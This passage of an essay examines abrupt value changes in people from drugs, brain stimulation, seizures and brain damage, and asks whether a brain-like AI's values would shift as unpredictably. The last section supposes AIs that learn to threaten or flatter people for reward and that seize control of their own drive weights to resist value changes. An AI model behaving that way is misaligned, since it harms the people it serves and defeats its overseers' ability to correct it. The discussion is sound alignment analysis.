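| 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 |

Her preference reverses when the weight falls below two-thirds. A small increase in dose could therefore change her behaviour a lot if she were close to that point, and hardly at all otherwise. If people reach that point at different doses, compulsions would correlate only weakly with dose, even though the drug caused them.

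V also can't rise unless Marta gambles, which may be why opportunity seems to matter. Ms. A already went to casinos, and the patients with gambling problems in the German study used the internet. In the North American study, compulsions were more common in the United States than in Canada.

### Evidence for and against this explanation

*Effects of dopamine on reinforcement learning and consolidation in Parkinson's disease* describes an influential experiment by Michael Frank and colleagues that tested whether medication changes what patients learn from. Patients repeatedly chose between two unfamiliar Japanese characters and were told whether each choice was correct. In the easiest pair, one character was correct 80% of the time and the other 20%. Patients learned better from being told they were wrong when they were off medication, and from being told they were right when they were on it.

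That comparison could partly reflect years of disease and treatment. Bódi and colleagues partly avoided this problem by studying patients who had never taken Parkinson's medication. *Dopaminergic Medication Modulates Learning from Feedback and Error-Related Negativity in Parkinson's Disease* reports that agonists made these patients better at processing rewards and worse at processing punishments. That paper, itself a pilot study, found that its own patients learned poorly from negative feedback whether or not they had taken their levodopa. This partly contradicts Frank's result, but the patients were also on agonists throughout, which could explain the difference.

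Stronger learning from wins may matter as much as weaker learning from losses. Weintraub and Mamikonyan describe a brain-imaging study in which agonists made patients with compulsions learn faster from gains. Doubling the effect of wins in the update rule gives the same result as halving the effect of losses, and Marta's estimate again settles at 0.14.

*Computational modelling reveals contrasting effects on reinforcement learning and cognitive flexibility* tested pramipexole and amisulpride, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors. If the explanation above were complete, the two drugs should have opposite effects, but in people addicted to stimulants both improved learning from positive feedback and reduced an excessive response to negative feedback. These people did not have Parkinson's disease, and a drug's effect may depend on how much dopamine someone has to begin with.

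The explanation also works better for gambling than for food. If a snack is worth 1 every time, Marta has no losses to learn from, so her estimate settles at 1 with or without the drug. The drug might stop her learning from stomach aches or weight gain, but that doesn't explain why Ms. A felt driven to eat food she no longer enjoyed.

The update rule also doesn't explain why Ms. A recovered so quickly. If Marta stopped the drug and never gambled again, her estimate would stay at 0.14 because no new losses would correct it. So the drug probably also affects how strongly a possible reward attracts someone at the moment of choice. *Disrupted reward processing in Parkinson's disease and its relationship with dopamine state*, which pooled 55 studies, provides some evidence for this. The largest impairment was in weighing options, where patients off medication gave much less weight to rewards.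 An agonist could push that weight too high, and the effect would fade as the drug left the body.

Weaker self-control is another possible explanation. Patients with compulsions tend to prefer immediate rewards to later ones when they are on agonists. But in *Risky decision-making and affective features of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, patients with compulsions had about the same impulsivity scores as the other two groups. The questionnaire may not work well in Parkinson's disease, so this is only modest evidence against this explanation.

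A new drug may help settle the role of D2 receptors. In September 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration approved tavapadon, the first agonist to target the D1 family instead of D2 and the related D3 receptors (Ciccone, 2026, *FDA Approves Tavapadon for the Treatment of Parkinson Disease*). If hidden losses at D2 receptors cause the compulsions, tavapadon should cause fewer of them. Its label warns of compulsive gambling and shopping, but the warning mirrors those for older agonists and doesn't show that the risk is equal. The main trials did not compare tavapadon with an older agonist, and the largest lasted only 27 weeks, probably too short to observe most compulsions.

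### The man who came to love Johnny Cash

Deep brain stimulation sends electrical pulses through electrodes implanted in the brain. Doctors use it to treat Parkinson's disease and sometimes severe psychiatric disorders. It can be switched off in seconds, whereas a drug takes time to leave the body.

*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a Dutch patient, "Mr. B.", who had had obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. Surgeons implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. Within six months of the operation, helped by behavioural therapy, his symptoms had gone from extremely severe to mild. He felt confident and called himself "Mr. B. II".

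Music had never been important to him, though for decades he had liked the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and Dutch-language songs. About half a year after surgery he happened to hear Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs and played almost nothing else for years. But whenever his stimulators ran down or accidentally turned off, he ignored Cash and went back to his old favourites.

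Mantione and colleagues didn't think Mr. B.'s love of Cash was a new obsession, because he enjoyed the music and didn't become anxious when he couldn't listen to it. They suggested that the songs suited his new confidence, since he imagined himself as the hero of a film while listening. If so, the stimulation may have changed his taste indirectly, by changing how he felt about himself.

The case would be stronger if someone had switched off Mr. B.'s stimulator without telling him and kept a record of what music he played, but Mantione and colleagues don't report such a test. Mr. B. said that Johnny Cash seemed to go together with the stimulation, so if he noticed when it stopped, his expectations could have influenced his choices.

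### Mania, changed goals and the dispute over personality

Stimulation can change much more than musical taste. In 2004 Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a Dutch man with Parkinson's disease who became manic under stimulation. Without it he was lucid but bedridden. When asked with the stimulator off, he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. In 2006 Michael Schüpbach and colleagues described French patients who could move far better after surgery but had lost interest in their work or wanted a different life.

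In *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, a few patients and relatives described more impulsive, selfish, emotional or withdrawn behaviour. Some of these changes disappeared after a few months and others lasted.

Researchers disagree about how common such changes are. Frédéric Gilbert and colleagues have argued that the ethical debate about stimulation and personality rests on very little first-hand evidence. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* similarly calls much of the debate speculative. The criticism is fair, because a patient can't judge from a few striking cases how likely a change is.

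*Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* replies that Parkinson's disease itself can alter mood, motivation and judgment, so a change noticed after surgery may have begun before it. *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* gives reasons to expect some psychological effects anyway. The electrodes are close to circuits for emotion and thought, living with a device may affect how people see themselves, and being able to move again can change their work and marriages.

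Changes in medication make the cause even harder to identify. After implanting electrodes to treat Parkinson's disease, doctors often reduce dopamine drugs, which can relieve compulsions but also leave patients apathetic. A man who loses interest in his career may be reacting to the lower dose rather than the electrodes. But stimulation can also have its own effects. Weintraub and Mamikonyan cite research in which patients made difficult choices more impulsively with the stimulator on, whether or not they had taken their medication.

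The two sides also mean different things by "personality". *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation* contrasts a definition limited to a person's traits with one that also includes movement and sensation. On the broader definition, almost any successful treatment for Parkinson's disease changes personality. In psychiatry, such a change may be the purpose of treatment. *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* quotes the view that treatment has failed if personality stays the same. Many patients hope to return to who they were before they became ill.

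It would be more informative to ask what changed and in how many patients. Researchers could assess patients before and after an operation and compare them with patients still waiting for one. The same design would suit tumour surgery.

### Where the desire was

Mr. B.'s return to the Rolling Stones shows that his old taste had survived years of little use, and suggests that his new taste depended on continuing stimulation. The electrodes could have altered a much wider network than the nucleus accumbens, so his return does not show that the love of Cash was located there.

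Suppose he would normally score a Stones song at 6 and a Cash song at 4, and the stimulation adds 5 to songs with a deep voice and a certain rhythm. The Cash song then scores 9, so he prefers it while the current is on. His preference reverses as soon as the current is switched on or off, though none of his learned scores has changed.

But under the update rule, years of enjoying Cash would have raised his learned score for Cash towards 9, so he should have kept playing Cash for a while after the batteries ran out. Perhaps he did learn, but his brain used what it had learned only while the stimulator was on, much as people sometimes remember things better in the state in which they learned them. He would then have had two sets of preferences, one for when the stimulator was on and one for when it was off.

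Playing Mr. B. unfamiliar singers who sound like Cash could have helped to tell these possibilities apart. He should have liked them immediately if the stimulation simply favours deep voices, but much less if he had learned to love Cash in particular. Learning seems to have played some part, because he listened almost exclusively to Cash and his interest began with a song he happened to hear.

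## Brain damage and seizures that change religion or politics

A faith that begins with seizures can outlast them, unlike Mr. B.'s interest in Johnny Cash, which disappeared whenever the current in his brain stopped. *Exploring the Neural Pathways of Faith* (Bazarra Castro, Martínez Macho and colleagues, 2026) describes a 53-year-old atheist in Spain with a tumour pressing on her right temporal lobe. At first she had brief attacks of déjà vu. Weeks after she started an anti-seizure drug, she began having attacks once or twice a day in which she was absolutely certain, for several minutes, that God existed. She started to pray and bought a rosary. The attacks and the overwhelming certainty stopped after surgeons removed part of the tumour, but she still believed, more calmly, and went on praying every day.

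The seizures seem to have given her the conviction, but her surroundings probably determined which religion she took up. Most people in Spain know what a rosary is for, even if they have never prayed.

### Conversions after seizures

In 1970 Kenneth Dewhurst and A. W. Beard described six people with temporal lobe epilepsy who had sudden religious conversions. One of them, a bus conductor, was collecting fares when a feeling of bliss came over him, and he told his passengers how pleased he was to be in heaven. He was elated for two days and remained religious for about two years. Then he had three seizures in three days, became elated again and said that his mind had cleared. He lost his faith, including his belief in an afterlife and in the divinity of Christ.

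His later seizures didn't make him more devout, which suggests that seizures don't produce religious belief as such. Perhaps each one made him very certain of whatever idea was on his mind. One man's history can't establish this, and Dewhurst and Beard chose patients who had converted, so their cases don't show how often seizures lead to conversion.

Religious conversion after a seizure must be rare. Bazarra Castro and colleagues report that between 0.4% and 3.1% of people with focal epilepsy, in which seizures start in one part of the brain, have religious experiences during a seizure. About 1.3% of all people with epilepsy have them after a seizure, as do 2.2% of those with temporal lobe epilepsy. Patients may keep quiet about these experiences, since systematic questionnaires find more of them than doctors otherwise hear about. But most don't amount to a conversion. *Isolated Hyperreligiosity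 in a Patient with Temporal Lobe Epilepsy* reports that intense religiosity after a seizure usually lasts for hours or days.

The Spanish woman's faith may have lasted because she learned from her seizures. If the attacks continued for a month, she had between 30 and 60 episodes of complete certainty about God, which could have taught her a lot under the simple update rule. Bazarra Castro and colleagues similarly think that she absorbed the experiences into her memory and identity. However, the surgeons could not remove all of the tumour, so a lasting change in her brain could also be sustaining her faith.

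### The disputed religious personality

In 1975, Stephen Waxman and Norman Geschwind made the broader claim that some people with temporal lobe epilepsy also change between seizures, becoming deeply religious, writing compulsively, talking at length about morality and losing interest in sex. Doctors call this pattern Geschwind's syndrome. Two years later, David Bear and Paul Fedio reported that patients with temporal lobe epilepsy scored higher than comparison groups on a questionnaire about such traits.

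Later studies weakened the claim. In 1982 Dan Mungas found that the same questionnaire did not distinguish these patients from people with psychiatric illnesses, which suggests it mostly detects general psychological trouble. In 1987 Don Tucker and colleagues found that people with temporal lobe epilepsy were no more religious than people with other kinds of seizures. Some patients clearly fit Geschwind's description, but that doesn't make it typical of the disease.

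The list of traits is also broad enough to fit many people who never had a seizure. *Saint Paul, the Apostle, and the Gastaut-Geschwind syndrome* counts philosophical concerns, emotionality and a sense of personal destiny among the traits, and concludes that Paul probably had temporal lobe epilepsy. Almost any religious leader who left many letters would match several of them.

### Frontal damage and fundamentalism

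Most other research on brain damage and religion measures fundamentalism. People score high on the usual questionnaire if they think that one set of teachings contains the essential truth about humanity and God, that believers must fight the evil opposed to it and keep to its old practices, and that those who do so have a special relationship with God. The questionnaire mixes what someone believes with how firmly they believe it, so an atheist who became much more rigid after a head injury would still get a low score.

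Asp, Ramchandran and Tranel (2012), in *Authoritarianism, Religious Fundamentalism, and the Human Prefrontal Cortex*, compared ten patients who had damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex with ten who had damage elsewhere in the brain. They also tested 16 people who had survived life-threatening illnesses that didn't affect the brain, in case facing death makes people more religious. The ventromedial patients were more fundamentalist and more authoritarian than both other groups. The true difference may be smaller than the study found. With ten people in a group, a difference usually has to be about 0.9 standard deviations or more to be statistically significant, and small studies that find a significant difference tend to overestimate its size.

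In a larger study, *Biological and cognitive underpinnings of religious fundamentalism*, Zhong, Cristofori and colleagues tested 119 American veterans about forty years after shrapnel or bullets entered their brains in Vietnam, along with 30 veterans without brain injuries. The 24 men with mainly ventromedial damage scored 0.71 standard deviations higher on fundamentalism than the 37 whose prefrontal cortex was largely spared. They outscored the uninjured men by a similar amount, but that difference was not statistically significant. Among all the injured men, the amount of prefrontal damage explained only 3.5% of the variation in fundamentalism.

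Neither team measured religious belief before the injury. The ventromedial patients in the 2012 study said that some of their beliefs had become stronger since then, but they were relying on memory. The army had recorded the veterans' intelligence before they were wounded, but not their religion. The missing baseline matters less here than it would in a study of converts, who choose to convert. A soldier's faith doesn't affect which part of his brain shrapnel hits, so a difference between the groups is reasonable evidence that the location of the damage mattered. The comparison can't show how much any one man changed, and forty years of living with an injury could also have affected his faith through his marriage or his work.

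In *A neural network for religious fundamentalism derived from patients with brain lesions*, Ferguson, Asp and colleagues (2023) studied 106 of the Vietnam veterans and 84 patients from Iowa. They used lesion network mapping, which uses scans of healthy brains to find the regions normally connected to the damaged areas. In both groups, patients whose lesions were connected to a network mainly in the right frontal and parietal lobes tended to be more fundamentalist. The two groups' maps correlated at 0.82.

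That correlation is less impressive than it seems, because by the researchers' own test, maps this similar would turn up by chance about one time in fifty. This fits the critics' point that the method's maps tend to look alike. A better test is how well the map from one group predicts individuals' scores in the other. Those correlations were 0.21 to 0.29, so the maps accounted for 4 to 8% of the variation in scores. Ferguson and colleagues themselves warn that people with damage in this network may not be fundamentalists.

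### Patients tested before and after surgery

The best evidence of change comes from patients who answered questions before and after brain surgery. Urgesi's *The spiritual brain* measured their self-transcendence, which includes spiritual belief and a feeling of being part of something larger than oneself. Self-transcendence rose after surgery that damaged the back of the parietal lobes, and the change was unusually fast for a stable personality trait. Discover's *Damage to One Brain Region Can Boost "Transcendent" Feelings* adds that patients with parietal tumours already scored higher than patients with frontal tumours before surgery, so the tumours may have begun the change. The frontal patients' scores did not change after surgery.

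In 2022 Michael Ferguson and colleagues analysed the spiritual belief scores of 88 patients from that study. Brigham and Women's Hospital reports that after surgery 30 became less spiritual, 29 became more spiritual and 29 stayed the same. Brain surgery evidently doesn't push people towards religion in general. Random noise in the questionnaire would also produce an even split, so what the result means depends on whether the patients whose scores rose had lesions in different places from those whose scores fell.

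Ferguson's team thought the difference came from a circuit centred on the periaqueductal grey, a small region of the brainstem involved in pain and fear. In 105 Vietnam veterans, the lesions' connections to this region were related to whether the men called themselves religious. But the veterans answered a single yes-or-no question decades after their injuries, and the objections to lesion network mapping apply here too. Healey, Sanchez-Gama and colleagues (2026) applied the method to the same 88 surgical patients in *A network for self-transcendence derived from patients with brain lesions*, so their results don't come from new people.

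*Frontal lobe and religiousness* (Viana, Silva and colleagues, 2009) describes an unusual case in which an independent witness knew the patient before her injury. An 84-year-old Brazilian woman bruised both frontal lobes in a fall. Two weeks later she became much more devoted to Spiritism and began going to a spiritual centre every day. Her psychotherapist, who had been seeing her for four months before the fall, noticed the change, and so did her family. Her behaviour was otherwise normal, so a general loss of self-control is unlikely to explain it. But her age and the fall itself could also have made her think more about the afterlife.

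### Political interest without a change of side

Brain damage seems to affect how much people care about politics more clearly than which side they take. Mass General Brigham's *Brain Circuit Associated with Intensity of Involvement Across the Political Spectrum Identified* describes a study by Shan Siddiqi and colleagues of 124 Vietnam veterans with brain injuries. Men whose lesions were connected to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the upper outer part of the frontal lobes, followed and discussed politics more. Men whose lesions were connected to the amygdala and part of the temporal lobes followed and discussed it less. The location of the damage was unrelated to whether the men were liberal or conservative.

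In The Tribune's *Damage to brain region that helps with 'self-control' could intensify political passions*, Jordan Grafman, one of the researchers, concludes that emotion shapes how people express political beliefs they already have. He may be right, but nobody recorded the veterans' politics before they were wounded. If similar damage had made some conservatives liberal and some liberals conservative, the changes would have cancelled out, and the study would still have found no link between lesions and ideology.

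### Changes of allegiance in dementia

The clearest cases of people switching sides come from frontotemporal dementia, a disease that destroys the frontal and temporal lobes over several years. In 2001 Bruce Miller and colleagues looked for dramatic changes in dress, politics, religion or other lasting preferences among 72 patients. One woman, a well-dressed lifelong conservative, became an animal rights activist who wore baggy trousers and said that Republicans should be removed from the earth. Another gave up designer clothes and French food for cheap beads and fast food.

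Seven of the 72 patients had changed this much. In six of them, the disease had mainly affected the frontal lobe on the non-dominant side, usually the right. Only one of the 65 patients without this pattern had changed. The location of the damage therefore predicted well who would change, though seven is a very small number of cases. A scan could not have predicted the direction of the change, such as one woman taking up animal rights and another taking up fast food.

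The activist's values may not have changed as much as her politics. Concern for animals belongs with universalism on Schwartz's circle of values, but wishing to be rid of half the country does not. She may have always had strong opinions and applied them to a new cause, or she may have always been fond of animals. Her changes were also gradual compared with a seizure, because her disease progresses slowly.

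*Semantic dementia*, a review of how culture influences dementia, reports that religiosity intensifies more often in frontotemporal dementia than in Alzheimer's disease or dementia with Lewy bodies. Some patients also become obsessed with sweet food or music, and the review suggests that the disease changes what people find rewarding. If so, the increased religiosity and these obsessions might have much the same cause.

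Other patients develop beliefs that no religion or party teaches. *Neuroanatomical and cellular degeneration associated with a social disorder* compares two people who acquired rigid new systems of belief. One pursued positivity and spirituality, which are common pursuits, while the other built a complex set of values around positivity and the physical features and behaviour of pigs.

### Less doubt or less flexibility

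Erik Asp and Daniel Tranel explain the link between frontal damage and fundamentalism with their false tagging theory. They propose that people believe the ideas they understand unless the prefrontal cortex marks them as doubtful, so damage to it leaves people believing more of those ideas. On this theory, the beliefs come from whatever the person already knew or hears next, not from the damage itself.

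Suppose Marta accepts a claim when its appeal to her is greater than her doubt. Her brother's church has an appeal of 3, a neighbour's UFO group has an appeal of 1, and her doubt is 4, so she accepts neither. If an injury lowers her doubt to 2, she joins the church but still ignores the UFO group. If her brother had been a Buddhist, the same injury might have made her a Buddhist.

Asp, Manzel and colleagues (2012), in *A Neuropsychological Test of Belief and Doubt*, tested the theory on something other than religion. They showed 18 patients with ventromedial damage, 21 with damage elsewhere and a group of healthy people eight advertisements that the US Federal Trade Commission had judged misleading. According to *Benefit of the doubt*, a commentary by the same group, the ventromedial patients believed the claims more and were keener to buy the products, even when the advertisement included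 a disclaimer. Differences in intelligence, memory or reading ability did not explain this. The experiment is good evidence for the theory because none of the patients had a lifelong attachment to the products.

Zhong and colleagues favour a different explanation, that less flexible people revise their beliefs less. Their veterans with larger dorsolateral lesions tended to do worse on a card-sorting task in which the rule kept changing, and men who did worse on it tended to be more fundamentalist. The men were also less open to new experiences, but openness was related to fundamentalism in the uninjured veterans too, so some of the injured men may have been less open before they went to war.

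These explanations are easy to confuse because each predicts that a man raised in a strict church will become more fundamentalist after frontal damage. Their predictions differ for people from other backgrounds.

| Explanation | A devout patient | An atheist patient | A patient who meets a persuasive new group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less doubt | Becomes more certain | May accept a religion that others recommend | Joins more easily than before |
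| Less flexibility | Keeps the same faith | Stays an atheist | Joins less easily than before |
| New feelings of bliss or meaning | Becomes more devout | May convert without any persuasion | Joins if the group makes sense of the feelings |

The Spanish woman fits the last explanation best, since she felt suddenly certain during seizures and nobody seems to have been trying to convert her. Ventromedial patients may be more credulous and dorsolateral patients more rigid, in which case both research groups could be right about different kinds of damage. Frontal surgery did not change the surgical patients' self-transcendence, which is some evidence against the doubt theory. The theory could still be right, because a person can feel at one with the universe without thinking that any scripture is infallible.

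This explanation would fit less well with patients who became devout but remained as sceptical as ever about advertisements, rumours and rival religions. It also doesn't easily account for people who lose a belief, since rejecting a belief is hard to do with less doubt. The conservative woman had to reject opinions she had held all her life, and the bus conductor rejected his faith. A defender could reply that a new idea displaced the old ones, as can happen in a network of linked beliefs. That reply would be more convincing if someone had been urging the new idea on these patients beforehand.

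The claim that the content of the new beliefs comes from what a person already knew is harder to refute. Even the strangest case seems to fit, since everyone has heard of pigs. One test would be to give judges the life histories of twenty patients and a shuffled list of their new beliefs, and ask them to match each patient to a belief. Judges who guessed would get one match right on average. If judges who used the histories did no better, the patients' pasts would not explain what they came to believe. If patients with similar damage took up the same belief whatever their background, the damage itself would seem to supply the content.

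Doctors would need to know much more about their patients' beliefs to run such a test. Northwestern University's *Study identifies brain areas that influence political intensity* (2025) reports that assessments after a brain injury rarely include questions about changes in political behaviour, and that Grafman thinks they should.

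## Whether a brain-like artificial learner would change as abruptly

The argument that a brain-like AI's values would be hard to predict starts from people. A simple version runs:

1. Experience alone sometimes changes an adult's values abruptly.
2. A brain-like learner would have the mechanisms that make this possible.
3. Abrupt changes of value are hard to predict.
4. So a brain-like learner's values would be hard to predict.

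The word "alone" excludes most of the dramatic cases, which followed tumours, drugs, seizures or electrodes. A computer has none of these, so faults in its software need a separate argument. The evidence for learned change is weaker. The converts in Hong Kong and Macau changed only modestly over three years, and nobody measured militants' values before they joined. Still, a few people, such as Ratisbonne, seem to have changed greatly and quickly through experience, so the premise is probably true, but only in rare cases.

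Rare changes could still matter if a company ran many copies of one AI. About 0.9% of the Dutch adults converted to Christianity over eleven surveys. At that rate, about 9,000 out of a million copies that each learned separately would change. But copies that start out identical and do similar work might all change together, or not at all.

Whether an AI would share the human mechanisms depends partly on its designers. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes argues that a useful AI must never stop learning about the world, but that engineers could pause or limit the learning that changes its desires.

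Other researchers want agents to keep adapting. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue that the best agents in real-world use never stop learning. Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, argue that when the environment keeps changing, prioritizing old knowledge can slow adaptation. Engineers can therefore choose how firmly an AI holds on to what it has learned, whereas nobody can choose this for a person who converts.

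The weakest premise is that abrupt changes are hard to predict. Marta's preference flipped within a week of her first going to the congregation's meetings, and we could calculate when it would flip. Byrnes gives reasons to expect a brain-like learner to be predictable in some ways and unpredictable in others.

### Where continued learning leads

The reward function keeps correcting the value function, so over time the learner's desires more closely match whatever the reward function scores highly. Anyone who can read the reward function can therefore roughly predict how those desires will change.

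Byrnes thinks people work in much the same way. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, he argues that adults are rarely stuck with what they learned as children, because they move house, change jobs and fall in love, trying many ways of living and keeping those that suit their innate drives. This fits the twin evidence that families have less influence on religiousness once children leave home.

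An AI's eventual desires may be foreseeable and still very bad. Suppose engineers reward an AI whenever people give it positive feedback. They want it to be helpful, but it could also get positive feedback by threatening people. Byrnes calls this danger over-sculpting, because learning has fitted the AI's desires too closely to a flawed reward function. He adds that knowing where the desires will end up isn't enough to predict the steps along the way, just as someone who expects a chess program to win still can't predict its next move.

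The timing is also hard to predict. Just as people don't become addicted to cocaine by reading about it, an AI could know that making threats would bring a huge reward without wanting to make any, because it would judge that plan by its current value function.

A single experience might be enough to change what a brain-like AI prefers to do. Suppose the AI scores its ordinary work at 10 and making threats at 0, but its first threat brings a reward of 100. With a learning rate of 0.25, the score for threats rises to 25, and the AI now prefers them to its work. Its engineers could have known for years that its preferences might shift in this direction, but not when, because the timing depended on when the AI first tried a threat.

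A brain-like AI might also avoid experiences that would change its values. Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted, and he expects an AI with long-term goals to protect them in similar ways. He imagines a man who desperately wants to prevent nuclear war and is halfway through a disarmament project. The man would refuse a drug that made him content with the world as it is, because he would then abandon the project.

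Byrnes considers goal preservation a strong tendency with exceptions, since people often welcome changes in what they want as they grow older. One commenter replied that ordinary people don't pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them. If so, a very capable learner might change its values less often than people do, especially if it could edit its own learning rates.

### What the learner credits first

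When a reward arrives, the brain has to work out what to credit. Byrnes proposes that, roughly, it credits whatever the person is thinking about at that moment. Someone who wins a prize may credit their hard work or their lucky underwear. Once one thought predicts the reward well, there is no prediction error left to learn from, so an equally good predictor that appears later gets no credit. Psychologists call this blocking.

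As a result, the order of experiences can matter. Suppose an AI tutor gets a reward of 10 whenever a pupil looks pleased, and a clear explanation pleases pupils just as much without a compliment as with one. The tutor keeps a score for each thing it does. It predicts the reward by adding the scores for whatever it is doing at the time, and splits any correction equally among those scores. Two copies of the tutor give the same lessons in a different order.

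| Order of lessons | Score for explaining | Score for complimenting |
|---|---|---|
| Many explanations alone, then many with compliments | 10 | 0 |
| Many explanations with compliments, then many alone | 10 | 5 |

The copy that starts with explanations alone credits them with the whole reward, so it gives compliments no credit when it adds them later. The other copy starts by explaining and complimenting together, and gives each half the credit. When it later explains without complimenting, its score for explaining rises to 10, but its score for complimenting stays at 5. It ends up valuing flattery, though both copies have taught the same lessons in a different order.

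More experience can remove the difference. If the flattering copy goes back to doing both, it expects 15 and gets 10, so both scores fall by 2.5. Each further round of mixed lessons and then plain ones halves its score for compliments. But if engineers freeze its desires after the plain lessons, it will keep wanting to flatter.

Byrnes also describes the opposite of over-sculpting, a danger he calls under-sculpting. If an AI's desires stop updating early, they may depend on its training environment, or even on the random numbers used to start its training. He considers this a minor problem because engineers could still make some guesses about the result. A commenter on *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* was less confident that experience corrects early accidents. The commenter argued that there are so many possible ways of living that someone who starts with one may need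 more than a lifetime to reach another.

Some learned reactions also help sustain themselves. If the thought of a spider sets off alarm in someone's body, the alarm can seem to confirm that spiders are dangerous. Thousands of encounters with harmless spiders may then fail to correct the fear. Byrnes thinks such reactions are exceptions, but an AI with the same kind of circuit could have them too.

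### New ideas and old goals

A new idea can disrupt a goal even if the rewards stay the same. Suppose engineers have given an AI a fixed desire to be helpful, and it considers persuading an unhappy religious fundamentalist to give up their faith. This might make the person happier, but they haven't asked for it, and the AI's concept of helpfulness was never precise enough to determine whether this would count as helping.

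Byrnes thinks a human would keep imagining the situation and noticing how it felt until they reached a view. An AI without human-like social instincts couldn't do this. It might form a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace its old concept of helpfulness with new ones that start with a neutral score. It would then become indifferent to people it used to help, which would look to an observer like an abrupt loss of values.

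This could happen without any outside event. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), Byrnes points out that mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics. An AI could similarly arrive at new ideas about people or morality just by thinking, so engineers who monitored only what it read and whom it talked to would get no warning.

Losing a religion is probably a poor guide to how disruptive this could be. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), another post by Byrnes, quotes the writer Wei Dai, who doubted that loss of faith is a severe crisis of this kind. Someone who stops believing in God still believes in themselves, other people and ordinary matter. An AI that came to see the world as only microscopic particles would have to rethink much more.

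Byrnes sees no clean solution. If an AI's desires keep updating, new technology will eventually create situations in which its reward function no longer matches what its designers intended. If its desires stop updating, its concepts will change until those desires no longer mean what they did. In 2026 he leaned towards letting most desires keep changing, as they do in people, and relying on the AI to protect the values it considers important. A forecaster would then need to know which values the AI would choose to protect.

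### Compassion for people who are absent

Constant updating could also gradually erode compassion. Suppose Marta sometimes breaks a promise to a friend who lives abroad, gains by it and is never found out. Under the simple update rule, she should learn each time that cheating absent friends benefits her, but most people don't seem to learn this.

Byrnes suggests that the brain learns what counts as a person only when people are present. Built-in brainstem circuits respond to faces, voices and touch, and while they are active they train a model that recognises people. When nobody is there, the learning rate drops to zero, but the model still responds to thoughts. Marta can therefore feel bad about her friend abroad, and being alone doesn't teach her to stop.

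Byrnes illustrates this with an imaginary button that would destroy a planet of peaceful aliens whom no human will ever meet, in exchange for a small bubble tea for his spouse. He wouldn't press it, because the thought of the aliens suffering is itself unpleasant. One commenter guessed that at least 1 to 5% of people would keep pressing such buttons, and attributed much human decency to dependence on others and the fear of getting caught. Byrnes agreed that many people can be callous, but he uses human kindness only to show that a brain can produce it.

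In the 2026 post, he writes that he had overstated the link between paused learning and kindness. Pausing by itself tends to produce phobias and excessive caution. Kindness also needs a reward function that responds to the belief that someone else is happy or suffering. The pause may therefore help explain why compassion lasts, but not why people have it.

The proposal is a hypothesis about circuits that neuroscientists haven't fully mapped, so it isn't yet a reason to expect stable compassion in an AI. The human version also depends on seeing, hearing and touching people. An AI that interacted with people mainly through text would need another signal to trigger learning. If that signal also responded to chatbots, the AI might learn from how it treated chatbots that it could ignore people's feelings too.

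### Changing the weights

Desires can also change without any learning. Byrnes suggests that a brain-like AI could keep a separate forecast for each of its drives, and that its steering subsystem could combine them as a weighted average. Suppose the drives are curiosity and sociability. An evening of study scores 0.9 for curiosity and 0.2 for sociability, while an evening of conversation scores 0.3 and 0.8. Study has the higher average if curiosity has more weight, and conversation does if sociability has more, so changing the weights can change which plan the AI prefers without changing its forecasts.

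| Weight on curiosity | Weight on sociability | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.690 | 0.450 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.557 | 0.545 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.543 | 0.555 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.410 | 0.650 |

The AI chooses to study when the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, and to talk when they are reversed, even though its beliefs and its forecasts for each drive stay the same. The ranking flips when the weights are equal, so shifting the first weight from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the AI's choice, while a much larger shift from 0.7 to 0.51 does not.

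Byrnes compares an abrupt change in an AI's desires to nausea, which can make even the thought of cake unpleasant. He considers the capacity for such change a valuable safety feature because engineers could redirect an AI's deepest desires at once. But an AI with long-term plans might try to take control of its weights to prevent changes that could stop it from carrying out those plans.

Separate forecasts could also explain why some patients recover so quickly. Suppose Mr. B.'s stimulator only raised the weight on one drive, such as the drive to feel powerful. He could have learned, correctly, that Johnny Cash's songs satisfied that drive. When the current stopped, the drive would matter less to him, and he would go back to the Rolling Stones without having to unlearn anything. The schoolteacher's urges may have faded after surgery for a similar reason.

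This explanation is hard to disprove, because it can account for almost any quick reversal and nobody has measured such weights in a patient. It also doesn't fit every case. The Spanish woman kept praying after her seizures stopped, which looks more like something she had learned. If Parkinson's drugs make patients learn too little from their losses, the drugs distort the forecasts themselves, and those errors could outlast the drugs.

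An AI's engineers would have a large advantage over doctors, because they could read the weights and calculate when the AI's ranking of two known plans would reverse. They couldn't do this for plans the AI hadn't yet invented, so a small change in the weights could still have surprising results.

### Culture against innate drives

These forecasts assume that the reward function largely determines what a learner ends up wanting. In a comment on Byrnes's 2025 post, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that culture creates much of human morality. For most of history, people lived alongside slaves and saw their suffering every day, but few objected. Millidge thinks people can reason their way to wider compassion, teach it to others and eventually come to feel it. In his view, new values can begin in the world-model and spread to the value function.

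Byrnes replied that people absorb culture because their innate drives make them want to, particularly from people they admire. Even unusual moral movements appeal to something innate, such as compassion or anger at injustice, and nobody campaigns for a cause with no innate appeal, such as trees having an even number of leaves.

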